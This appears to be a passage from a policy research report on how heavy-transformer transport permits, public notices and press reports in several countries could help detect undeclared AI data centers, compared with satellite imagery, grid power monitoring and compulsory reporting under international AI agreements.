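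| Main weight limits | 150 tons for a Special Order | 40 tons for any permit | 49 tons for any permit, 100 for an escort plan | 144 tons, without the tractor, for a review by regional officials |
| Who else must know? | Police, road and bridge authorities | Road authorities on the route; sometimes railways, waterway offices and police | Every province on the route; police above 100 tons | Regional road officials |
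| What does the public see? | Notices from utilities, councils and the road agency | Company announcements and enthusiasts' reports | Press reports on selected moves | Permission letters, under a 2025 rule |
| Can outsiders request records? | Yes, usually with an answer in 20 working days | Depends on the state | Yes, except for state secrets and other exempt records | Citizens can, usually with an answer in 30 days |

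A 200 MVA data center transformer, estimated earlier at 125 US tons, weighs about 113 metric tons. If it made up the same share of the loaded vehicle's weight as transformers usually do in Ohio moves, the vehicle would weigh 183 to 199 metric tons, enough to require a Special Order in Britain and an escort plan in China. At the low weight estimate, the loaded vehicle for an 84 MVA unit would weigh about 95 to 103 metric tons, well below the British threshold and very close to the Chinese one.

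### Special Orders and Sunday convoys in Britain

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and main roads, approves the heaviest loads individually. According to the company's *Aide Memoire for notification requirements for the movement of Abnormal Indivisible Loads* (2022), a hauler needs this approval, called a Special Order, if the loaded vehicle weighs more than 150 tons. It may also be needed if the width is over 6.1 meters or the length is over 30 meters. The hauler must then give police five working days' notice and road and bridge authorities five days' notice.

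National Highways asks haulers to apply ten weeks ahead, but its application form, *Vehicle details for abnormal load movements authorised by Special Order* (2022), sets a minimum of eight. The form also asks for the trip's starting address. The agency invites manufacturers to ask about a move before they bid for the work, so its correspondence may mention a delivery before anyone has ordered the transformer.

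This timetable makes a records request more useful than it would be in most American states. Under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, a public body usually has 20 working days to answer. Someone who regularly asked for pending applications could get a reply before the load moved, unless officials withheld the details for security or commercial reasons.

Details of many British moves are available without an information request because officials or the owner announce them. When SP Energy moved a 186-ton transformer from the port of Heysham, in Lancashire, to Dumfriesshire, in Scotland, National Highways' *Drivers advised to plan for journeys as huge electricity transformer powers north* named the owner, the M6 motorway and the transformer's country of origin, Korea. It also said the trip would last from 9 a.m. on Saturday to 3 p.m. on Sunday. Holt Parish Council's *Mannington Substation*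 (2026) gave residents 26 days' notice of a delivery from Poole Harbour to a substation in Dorset. Such dates are provisional, and National Grid's *Yorkshire GREEN supergrid transformer deliveries near completion* warned that bad weather or a shortage of police escorts could change the schedule.

Some British notices also explain why a substation needs the transformer, which none of the American utility notices described earlier did. National Grid's *Supergrid transformer to be delivered as part of new substation construction* announced a 178-ton unit for a new substation between two named woods south of Sudbury, in eastern England. The substation will let the company remove an existing 132 kV line. Transformer Technology's *National Grid Prepares Transformer Delivery for Newport Substation Upgrade* (2026), published four days before a delivery in Newport, Wales, reported that the unit would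 support new grid connections at an existing substation. It did not name the customers, so a reader could not tell whether they included a data center.

Swaffham Town Council's *Abnormal load movements commencing January 2026* (2025) announced a larger series of moves, with nine transformer trips through Norfolk between January and July on a trailer up to 85 meters long. It gave the first three dates and an email list for the rest, but didn't name the owner or the substation. The convoys could travel only on Sundays, in daylight, at no more than 12 miles per hour, so someone watching from the road could have followed any of the nine to its destination.

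### Germany's closed permit system

German haulers need a permit for a vehicle over the ordinary 40-ton limit, and they apply through VEMAGS, an online system the German states share. *Verfahrenszweck*, a section of the system's rules in Bavaria's online law collection, describes it as a way to make permits more transparent, but only for registered and approved users. Applicants and authorities can check the progress of a case. The system also produces totals of open, completed and refused cases for each permit office, but these would contain no information about an individual transformer.

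Many officials can learn about a move before it happens. In Brandenburg, the bodies to consult include road authorities, counties, cities, municipalities, railways and waterway offices, according to Landesbetrieb Straßenwesen Brandenburg's *Genehmigungsverfahren für Großraum- und Schwertransporte im Land Brandenburg* (2025). They also include the police if the load needs a police escort.

In Germany, an outsider looking for a permit first has to find out which office issued it. Rhineland-Palatinate alone has 44 permit authorities, according to *Genehmigungsverfahren Großraum- und Schwertransport gemäß VwV-StVO zu § 29 Absatz 3 StVO* (2025), a guide from the state's transport ministry (MWVLW). A German hauler can apply where the trip starts or where the company has its head office or a registered branch. The permit for a transformer leaving Nuremberg could therefore be in a county office hundreds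 of kilometers away.

That choice may also determine whether the public can get the file, because Rhineland-Palatinate has a transparency law while Bavaria has no general freedom-of-information law. An outsider might therefore be able to request the permit for only one of two identical transformers leaving the same Bavarian factory.

Manufacturers and enthusiasts publish some details that the permit system does not. On January 24, 2018, Siemens (2018) announced that a 1,100 kV transformer was leaving its Nuremberg factory for China. A heavy-load vehicle would take it to the city's harbor, and it would continue by water through Rotterdam. *Short distance with obstacles*, an article from the model-vehicle maker Herpa, describes another transformer crossing a bridge. The transformer and its carrier weighed about 600 tons, and the whole convoy was more than 120 meters long. Such an article could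 help confirm that a delivery took place, but it can't help predict one.

### One permit for a trip across China

China's Ministry of Transport (交通运输部) sets the national rules in its 2016 regulation on oversize vehicles, *超限运输车辆行驶公路管理规定*. A vehicle with six or more axles generally needs a permit if it weighs more than 49 tons. For a trip across provincial borders, the hauler applies to the province where the trip starts, which forwards the application to the other provinces on the route within two working days. A decision on the heaviest loads can take up to 20 working days, not counting time to strengthen roads or bridges.

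The hauler then receives one pass for the whole trip. Before this system, haulers had to apply on paper to each province, according to *跨省大件运输并联许可试点工作方案*, the Ministry of Transport's (交通运输部) plan for testing online permits in 2016. The application lists the cargo's name and weight, the start and end points, the route and the travel times, so nobody would have to match permits from several places, as they would in the United States.

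Above 100 tons, the hauler must add an outline drawing and an escort plan, and the highway authority has to consult the traffic police. In Shanghai, the police comment on the proposed travel time and route, according to 上海市交通委员会's *高效办成大件运输“一件事”实施方案* (2025), a plan from the city's transport commission. In Jiangsu, officials told a manufacturer to keep a ledger of its passes, vehicles and trips, according to 紫牛新闻's news report *多部门联合送法进企业 筑牢大件运输安全防线* (2026).

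Shanghai is also building a database that would be very useful for finding new substations. It will combine past heavy-load routes with bridge calculations, roadworks and police restrictions, according to 上海市交通委员会's plan for automated permit reviews, *大件运输许可“智能审批”实施方案* (2026). An inspector with access to the database could learn more than a large team of roadside observers. But its purpose is to speed up permits, and the plan does not offer public access.

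It is unclear how much of a permit the public can see. The ministry's regulation requires authorities to process permits online and promptly publish "relevant information," without defining that phrase. Another article of the regulation requires a way for the public to look up illegal oversize trips, but no article requires this as clearly for legal ones. People can also request government records, though national rules exempt state secrets and information that could endanger public security or social stability.

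### Chinese publicity about grid projects

The fullest Chinese account of a transformer move is 环球网's *看大型设备如何奔赴建设一线(探访)*, a People's Daily feature from June 2024. It follows 345-ton transformers on a 38-day, 3,000-kilometer journey from a factory in Changzhou, near China's east coast, to the new Tianfu South substation in Sichuan. River vessels carried them up the Yangtze to Yibin, and a vehicle almost 100 meters long took them the last 156 kilometers by road. The final 16 kilometers had 36 bends, three bridges and 211 overhead obstacles.

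The next table adds two reports from the People's Government of Hunan Province, *Giant Transformer Transported from Hengyang* (2025) and *Transportation of 445-tonne Transformer Completed Successfully* (2026). The last entry comes from a report on the Chinese news portal 中华网, *430吨“巨无霸”过境 郴州西收费站拆岗亭让路 多方联动护航通行* (2026).

| Trip | Weight (tons) | Published destination | When the report appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
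| Changzhou to Sichuan, spring 2024 | 345, transformer alone | Tianfu South substation | Two months after arrival |
| Hengyang to the Hunan–Jiangxi border, August 2025 | 429, with vehicle | The border area | Day of departure |
| Hengyang to Changsha County, March 30 to April 1, 2026 | 445, with vehicle | Changsha 1,000 kV substation | Two days after arrival |
| Through Chenzhou, October 20, 2026 | 430, with vehicle | Hunan–Guangdong grid connection | Two days after it passed |

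Three of the four reports publicize major grid projects. The Sichuan feature praises the crews' skill, and the Hunan government described the Changsha transformer's trip as "arduous" and the project as a national priority. Editors had good reason to cover these moves, but they might not cover the move of an 84 MVA transformer for a data center.

The August 2025 report is closer to routine disclosure. It gives the vehicle's size and weight but only the provincial border as a destination, much like Maryland's notice of a transformer traveling to the Pennsylvania line. Still, because two of the four trips began in Hengyang, an observer could learn more by watching the roads out of that city than by watching a random highway.

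### More detailed disclosure in India and Alberta

India's Ministry of Road Transport and Highways issues permits through a national website. Under its *Online Permission for Movement of Single Indivisble Unit ODCs/OWCs Consignment* (2025), the sender or recipient must enter the cargo's type and weight, the names and addresses of both companies, and the postal codes of the origin and destination. The hauler then enters a route with at least one intermediate stop for every 100 kilometers, and the vehicle must carry a tracking device. Texas's list of required information, by contrast, includes neither the buyer nor the delivery address.

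For lighter loads, the website issues permission as soon as the hauler pays. For trailer combinations above 144 tons, regional officials have up to seven days to check the bridges on the route. In both cases the permission letter appears on the ministry's website. The trip must normally begin within seven days of the permission, so someone who checked the site daily could get up to a week's warning. The value of that warning depends on whether the letter repeats the recipient's name and postal code, which the circular does not specify.

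The system covers only National Highways, so it may not show the last few kilometers of a route. Haulers may also ignore it. An older article in Projects Monitor put oversize and overweight moves on these highways at about 200 a month, and reported that the ministry was receiving few applications. If applications are still rare, a missing permission letter would be poor evidence that no transformer had reached a site.

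Australian notices can show where a transformer is going, so a permit search isn't always needed. Fully Loaded's *Plan ahead to avoid transformer transport to Koonoomoo* warned drivers that a 65-meter vehicle would take three days to carry a transformer from Melbourne to Koonoomoo, a small place near the New South Wales border.

In Canada, the Government of Alberta published a detailed notice two days before a super-heavy load left Edmonton. The load was a vessel for processing natural gas, 104 meters long and 523 tons with its support equipment. *Super-heavy load affects travel in central Alberta* (2026) gave the street address of the factory, the roads for each of seven days, and five places where the load would stop, with arrival times.

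The directions end on Aostra Road, north of Fort McMurray, with the words "west and south into site." The notice does not name the site's owner, but a map would narrow the possibilities considerably. With a similar notice for a transformer, an observer could photograph the transformer several times and find its substation without following it.

### What could a secretive government hide?

| Trace | Could the government suppress it? | What would remain? |
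|---|---|---|
| Public notice | Yes, by not issuing one | Road closures and escorts |
| Permit | Yes, by keeping it secret | Copies held by officials and the hauler |
| Domestic press report | Yes, if it controls the press | Witnesses and their photographs |
| The convoy | Only partly, with night travel and covers | A long, slow vehicle |
| Foreign supplier's record | Not directly | Company announcements and foreign port records |
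| Ship movement | Partly | Signals received by foreign satellites |
| Satellite image | Not if a foreign company takes it | The finished substation, if not the trip |

China's permit regulation already allows for secrecy. The ordinary rules apply by analogy to classified cargo for the military or defense research, unless the state has special rules for it. A government could treat equipment for a secret data center the same way. It would still have to involve highway officials and police along the route, so they would know about the permit even if the public didn't.

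Preparing the road also attracts attention. In Chenzhou, officials removed a toll booth so the 430-ton vehicle could leave the expressway. Crews on the Sichuan route widened narrow sections, strengthened bridges and cleared low obstacles. A government could cover a transformer and order the local press to ignore it, but people along the road would still see the work and the convoy. It could avoid much of this by choosing smaller transformers or delivering to a private dock.

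A foreign purchase creates records that the buyer doesn't control. In March 2026, a 446-ton Hitachi Energy transformer left Ludvika, Sweden, for Shanghai, according to Transformer Technology's *Record-Size Transformer Begins Journey from Sweden to China* (2026). Breakbulk News reported its route through two Swedish ports, its expected arrival in midsummer and the Chinese transmission project it was for. The same article gave a weight of 820 tons, which almost certainly included the vehicle. If so, the transformer made up 54 percent of the total, close to the proportion in the Ohio moves.

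The buyer could have asked Hitachi Energy to keep the order confidential, or bought the transformer at home. The Swedish unit is the model for seven identical ones that Hitachi Energy plans to build in China. Those seven need not pass through a foreign port, so foreign shipping records might show only one of the eight.

Domestic deliveries are also easier to hide on the water. A government could stop receivers along its rivers from sharing ships' signals, or tell a vessel to switch off its transmitter. Foreign satellites could still photograph the vessel or a parked convoy, but without a notice of the move, their operators would not know when or where to look.

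The lack of a public report is stronger evidence that a transformer was secret where most ordinary moves become public. Suppose 1 move in 100 is secret and never reported. If the public hears about 20 percent of the others, an unreported transformer has only about a 1 percent chance of being secret. If the public hears about 95 percent of them, the chance rises to 17 percent. Chinese coverage appears to favor major grid projects, so an unreported transformer there would probably not be unusual.

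## What do these traces add to satellite images, grid filings and power data?

A transformer delivery is better evidence of a project's progress and how much power it could use than of its location, because grid filings, land records and satellite images can all reveal a large American data center long before its transformers arrive. Satellite images show only the outside of a site, so they are limited as evidence of how much power it could use. A delivery is also stronger evidence than a filing that a project is going ahead, since a filing describes only a plan and few buyers would take delivery of a transformer that costs millions of dollars unless they meant to use it.

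### Where the delivery falls in a project

The lead times in this table for the transformer order and rail clearance come from the waits and schedules described earlier. The others are rough estimates, and the stages can overlap or occur in a different order.

| Stage | Time before the site has power | Main trace | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for grid power | Several years | Filings by utilities and grid operators | Often, though not always with the customer's name |
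| Siting hearing for a new line | Years | Case file with route maps | Yes |
| Transformer order | Two and a half years or more | Contract and factory records | Rarely |
| First rail clearance | Two years or more | Railroad's file | No |
| Land clearing | Many months | Satellite images, building permits | Yes |
| Road permit | Weeks to months | State or local permit file | In some states |
| Delivery | At least two weeks | Convoy, notices, photographs | Yes, if someone is watching |
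| Energization | None | Meter readings | Usually only the utility |

The two-week minimum applies to an emergency schedule, for which the U.S. Department of Energy allows about 16 days between placing a transformer on its pad and energizing it. In that time a crew has to refit the bushings and radiators, fill the tank with oil and test the unit.

No average time between a transformer's arrival at a new substation and its energization appears to be public. The usual interval is probably several weeks to many months, because a transformer can arrive before the power line, the switches or the customer's building is ready. The western utility PacifiCorp (2018) wants certain checks on a vendor-installed transformer as soon as possible after it reaches its pad or a storage location, so early testing doesn't mean that power will follow soon. If PacifiCorp installs the unit itself, it has to approve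 the results before the transformer leaves the railcar or truck, which could keep the load at a siding for longer.

### A campus that appeared in filings first

Paperwork can start early, as it did for a planned data center campus at Piketon, Ohio. *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line* (Salley, 2026) reported in mid-October that the Ohio Power Siting Board would hear testimony on a 765 kV line to serve the campus. The line would run about 51 miles from the proposed Baku substation, near Piketon, to the existing Gavin substation. The board must approve the line before construction can begin, and its public case file includes route maps.

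PJM's filing with federal regulators names the line and the new substation, and links them to about 9,570 megawatts of data center demand. Anyone who read it would have known the site, voltage, purpose and approximate size. None of the American utility notices described earlier gave all four.

Analysts can also use the filing to predict the deliveries. If all the power came through Baku, the substation would need about 10,070 MVA of transformers at a power factor of 0.95. That is fourteen 750 MVA units with no spares, each weighing about 410 tons. Some of the power may arrive by other lines, so the actual number of units could be much lower.

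Knowing about the campus could also have misled someone watching the roads, who might easily have assumed that the transformer bound for US 68 was for the campus. It was due to pass through Piketon on November 4, eight days after the date set for the hearing. The state's notice gave a different destination, and a transformer for Baku would have been very early, because the board was still considering the line in mid-October.

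But the filing doesn't show that anyone will build the campus, and some developers ask for more power than they use. A series of 400-ton loads arriving at Piketon would be much stronger evidence that someone will build it.

### What proposals for verifying AI agreements include

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to check that nobody was running an undeclared data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence.

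They also list 15 supplementary measures, including information from data center suppliers. Data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal a hidden data center. A transformer manufacturer could be one of those suppliers, although the description does not single out transformers.

Baker and colleagues call these measures supplementary because each is limited or a determined government could get around it. But getting around one measure can expose the government to another. For example, a government that hid a data center underwater might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and someone there might report it. A secret transformer delivery would likewise require staff at the factory and the haulage company, and officials along the route, to keep quiet.

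*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) includes three measures similar to transformer tracking. Intelligence agencies could monitor power grids and off-grid generation, look for new power infrastructure in satellite images, and trace purchases of chips and other data center components.

Even so, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding data centers. A site with 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips uses about 6 megawatts, similar to 5,500 American homes, and developers may be able to train one AI system across many such sites. They think searching for data centers may work if an agreement only has to cover those with more than 50,000 chips. By their power figures, a site of that size would use about 65 megawatts, enough to need at least one transformer that would be a superload in Ohio, or several smaller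 ones.

Neither proposal makes transformer transport a main measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the measures in eight proposals, including these two. Its categories for finding hidden sites include satellite and aerial surveillance, power monitoring, whistleblowers and human intelligence. None covers transformer deliveries, but the categories are broad, so a proposal could still mention such deliveries in passing.

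### Finding data centers from permits and images

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI finds candidate sites for its catalog of large AI data centers through public sources and earlier research, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. The main clue in an image is the cooling equipment, because few other buildings of the same size need as much.

The catalog covered sites with 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. In separate work, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. For most chips, therefore, it knew the company but had not located the building, partly because the catalog includes only large sites.

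Transport records could reveal new candidate sites by showing transformers going to unfamiliar addresses. A delivery to a known site would help show when the next building there could get power. The records would seldom identify the owner, though.

Smaller data centers are also harder to identify in satellite images because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. At 1 megawatt, the owner can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. At 100 kilowatts, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive equipment outside.

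A test of automatic image recognition fits this pattern. The researcher Joshua Clymer built a classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt limit rests on this one analysis. They also warn that an owner who tried to conceal a site might be able to hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

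Transformer deliveries don't lower that limit, because a 10-megawatt site may never receive a conspicuous load. They are more useful for a larger site whose owner has disguised the cooling equipment or put the building underground, because the site still needs a great deal of power.

### Finding hidden chips from the power they use

Power data can reveal much smaller groups of chips. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates what inspectors could find on the American grid if they could trust its data. The smallest case is a group of 16 H100s, the largest number that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, would leave unregistered. Their servers use about 16 kilowatts, and cooling adds 60 percent, for a total of about 26 kilowatts, compared with 1.2 kilowatts for an average American household.

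These chips also run day and night, so a group of them has a load factor (average power use divided by peak use) close to 1, compared with about 0.5 for a typical business. In one sample of 796 buildings that each averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9, so a group of chips with its own meter would stand out.

Utilities can find unmetered loads by comparing the power leaving a substation with the sum of the customers' meter readings plus a small loss in the wires. An unexplained difference suggests a hidden user. The Canadian utility BC Hydro compared readings from about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall estimates that each grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as the 16 chips.

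It is harder to find chips on the premises of a larger business that shares its meter with them. Parshall assumes that the business must use at least five times as much power as the chips to disguise them, which leaves about 235,000 possible sites for a 16-chip group. Inspectors would then have to visit sites at random. If $m$ of $N$ possible sites hide chips and inspectors visit $n$ of them, the chance of finding at least one group is roughly

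$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^n$$

Training a model with $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations over two years would take about 130 groups. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one of them, inspectors would need to make about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. A run a tenth that size would take only 13 groups, so inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 a year. These figures assume that an inspector never overlooks the chips.

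This method works only after the chips start drawing power, and Parshall's analysis leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. A government could power such a site with naval reactors, for example. Scher and Thiergart count at least 100 on American vessels, with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts.

Transformer deliveries cannot reveal the small sites that the other sources miss. The smallest site that would need a superload in Ohio uses roughly a thousand times as much power as a 16-chip group. Deliveries could help reveal a large site that a government had left out of its power data, if the site needed new transformers and not just generators.

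### How the CIA measured hidden plants

Intelligence analysts have estimated the size of secret plants from electrical evidence. *The Decryption of a Picture* (Lowenhaupt, 1967) describes how the CIA worked out the power supply to Soviet nuclear sites in the Urals. The output of a plant that makes nuclear material is proportional to the power it uses, so the power supply showed roughly how much the Soviet Union could produce.

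In August 1958 Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst, found a photograph of the region's control room in a Soviet magazine. He had previously controlled the flow of power around Boston. The photograph showed a wall-sized diagram of power stations, substations and lines. Censors had covered the names and meters.

Reeves identified one station from the pattern of its transmission lines, which matched a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. A British delegation had counted the generators at two other stations, and those numbers matched the dots on the diagram. A Soviet book gave the length of a new line "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant.

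By April 1959 Reeves had estimated the enrichment plant's power supply at 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent. He used more than a hundred newspaper and journal references, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs taken from balloons. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and the images showed the estimate was only about 10 percent too high. The CIA's *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* later added satellite photographs of the region's power lines and stations, though cloud still hid some areas.

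Piketon once had an American enrichment plant of the same type. The data center campus planned there would use nearly ten times as much power as Reeves estimated for the Soviet plant.

The case is a better precedent for measuring a hidden plant than for finding one, because the CIA already knew or suspected where all three nuclear sites were. On the diagram, they appeared as large substations that no city needed. Someone looking for data centers can use the same clue. But the electrical evidence did not show what one of the sites was for. Lowenhaupt reports that the CIA learned only from U-2 photographs that it was a nuclear weapons factory and store.

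### How the methods compare

| Method | Smallest site | When it works | Main cost | Whose cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid and siting filings | No fixed limit, but large projects leave more records | Years before power | Analysts' time | Developers must file, and officials must publish |
| Epoch AI's permits and images | About 10 MW for images | From land clearing onward | Images and analysts' time | Nobody's for images, officials' for permits |
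| Parshall's grid analysis | About 26 kW | After the chips start running | Meter data and up to tens of thousands of inspections a year | Utilities and the government |
| Transport traces | No reliable limit, since even large sites can use small transformers | Usually days or weeks before delivery | Records requests and roadside observers | Nobody's for watching, officials' for permits |

Transport traces are the least reliable of the four sources for setting a minimum size. But they can appear before power data, and an observer on a public road can collect them without help from the utility or the site's owner. They also fail for different reasons, since cloud or a disguised roof can hide a site from satellites without affecting a road permit.

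### A workable monitoring process

Someone looking for unknown sites would start by collecting road permits, public notices, press reports and photographs. They would identify the transformer moves in these records and exclude those going to known projects. Satellite images can then narrow down the remaining sites before anyone visits.

The table tracks one year of permits in an imaginary state. The first number is close to Washington's superload count for 2023. The other numbers are assumptions, though the share going to new sites follows the earlier worked example.

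| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| Collect all superload permits | 2,300 permits |
| Keep electrical or vaguely described cargo of a plausible weight | 150 permits |
| Confirm which loads are large transformers | 30 transformers |
| Remove deliveries to existing substations, and spares | 14 transformers |
| Remove deliveries that match a public project | 3 transformers |
| Check images for turbines, solar panels or another obvious purpose | 1 or 2 transformers |

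Most of the work is in the early steps, and one person could probably do it for a single state. The list would be much longer if it included the smaller transformers that many data centers use.

Even when a transformer is going to a known project, the observer should compare the capacity delivered with the load in the public filings, because a developer could use a legitimate project to hide a data center. If a factory had asked for 50 megawatts but received four 200 MVA transformers, enough for 760 megawatts, the difference would be hard to explain.

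Even several identical transformers going to bare land are probably not for a data center, so the observer still needs images, which may show cooling equipment. If the images are inconclusive, the next step is to visit the public road outside, read the county's planning files and ask the utility. Only an inspector with legal authority could go in and look for chips. Baker and colleagues likewise suggest using images and open sources to choose which suspect sites to inspect.

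Such a process would miss many sites. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a hidden campus receives a superload by public road, a 70 percent chance that the observer gets the permit and recognizes the cargo, and an 80 percent chance that the transformer passes the later steps. The process would then find the campus only 28 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8).

Searching transport traces could still be worthwhile alongside a satellite search. If satellites find 80 percent of such campuses and the two methods miss sites independently, adding transport traces raises the total to about 86 percent. If concealment cuts the satellites' share to 50 percent, adding the traces raises the total to 64 percent. The gain would be smaller where one government could both disguise the building and keep the permit secret.

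### What governments could compel companies to report

An AI agreement could give inspectors records that the public can't see. Manufacturers' records would be the most useful, because they show each transformer's rating, buyer and destination long before it leaves the factory. Railroads could report their clearance requests, and haulers could report the route and arrival date.

| Question | Open sources | Compulsory reporting |
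|---|---|---|
| Who bought the transformer? | Sometimes in an invoice or notice | The manufacturer reports it |
| Where is it going? | Often clear only near the end of the trip | The manufacturer and railroad report it |
| How much warning is there? | Usually days or weeks | Up to about two years |
| Can inspectors see small transformers? | Seldom | Yes, if the rule covers them |
| What if it arrives by private siding? | Usually no public record | The railroad reports it |

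American buyers received only about eight transformers a day above 10 MVA in 2019, few enough that each could have its own entry in a register. Inspectors would update the entry when the transformer left the factory, changed carriers and reached its pad, and would ask about any unit that left the factory but had no recorded arrival.

The register would have to include spares and used transformers, because a developer could otherwise buy an old unit and move it without creating a new factory record. It would also need a new law in the United States, where railroads face limits on disclosing their customers' shipments. Utilities and manufacturers would want the register kept confidential for security reasons.

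Compulsory reporting works best against a company that is hiding a data center from its own government. A government that is breaking the agreement could order its railroads and factories to file false reports. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and a transformer register would have the same problem.

Foreign inspectors could reduce it by watching the factory gates. Scher and Thiergart suggest joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a declared data center, and cite the inspection rules of START, a US–Soviet nuclear arms treaty. Inspectors would have an easier job at a transformer factory than at a chip factory, because a 125-ton tank is much harder to smuggle out than chips. But most transformers have nothing to do with AI, so a government with few inspectors would probably send them to chip factories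 first.
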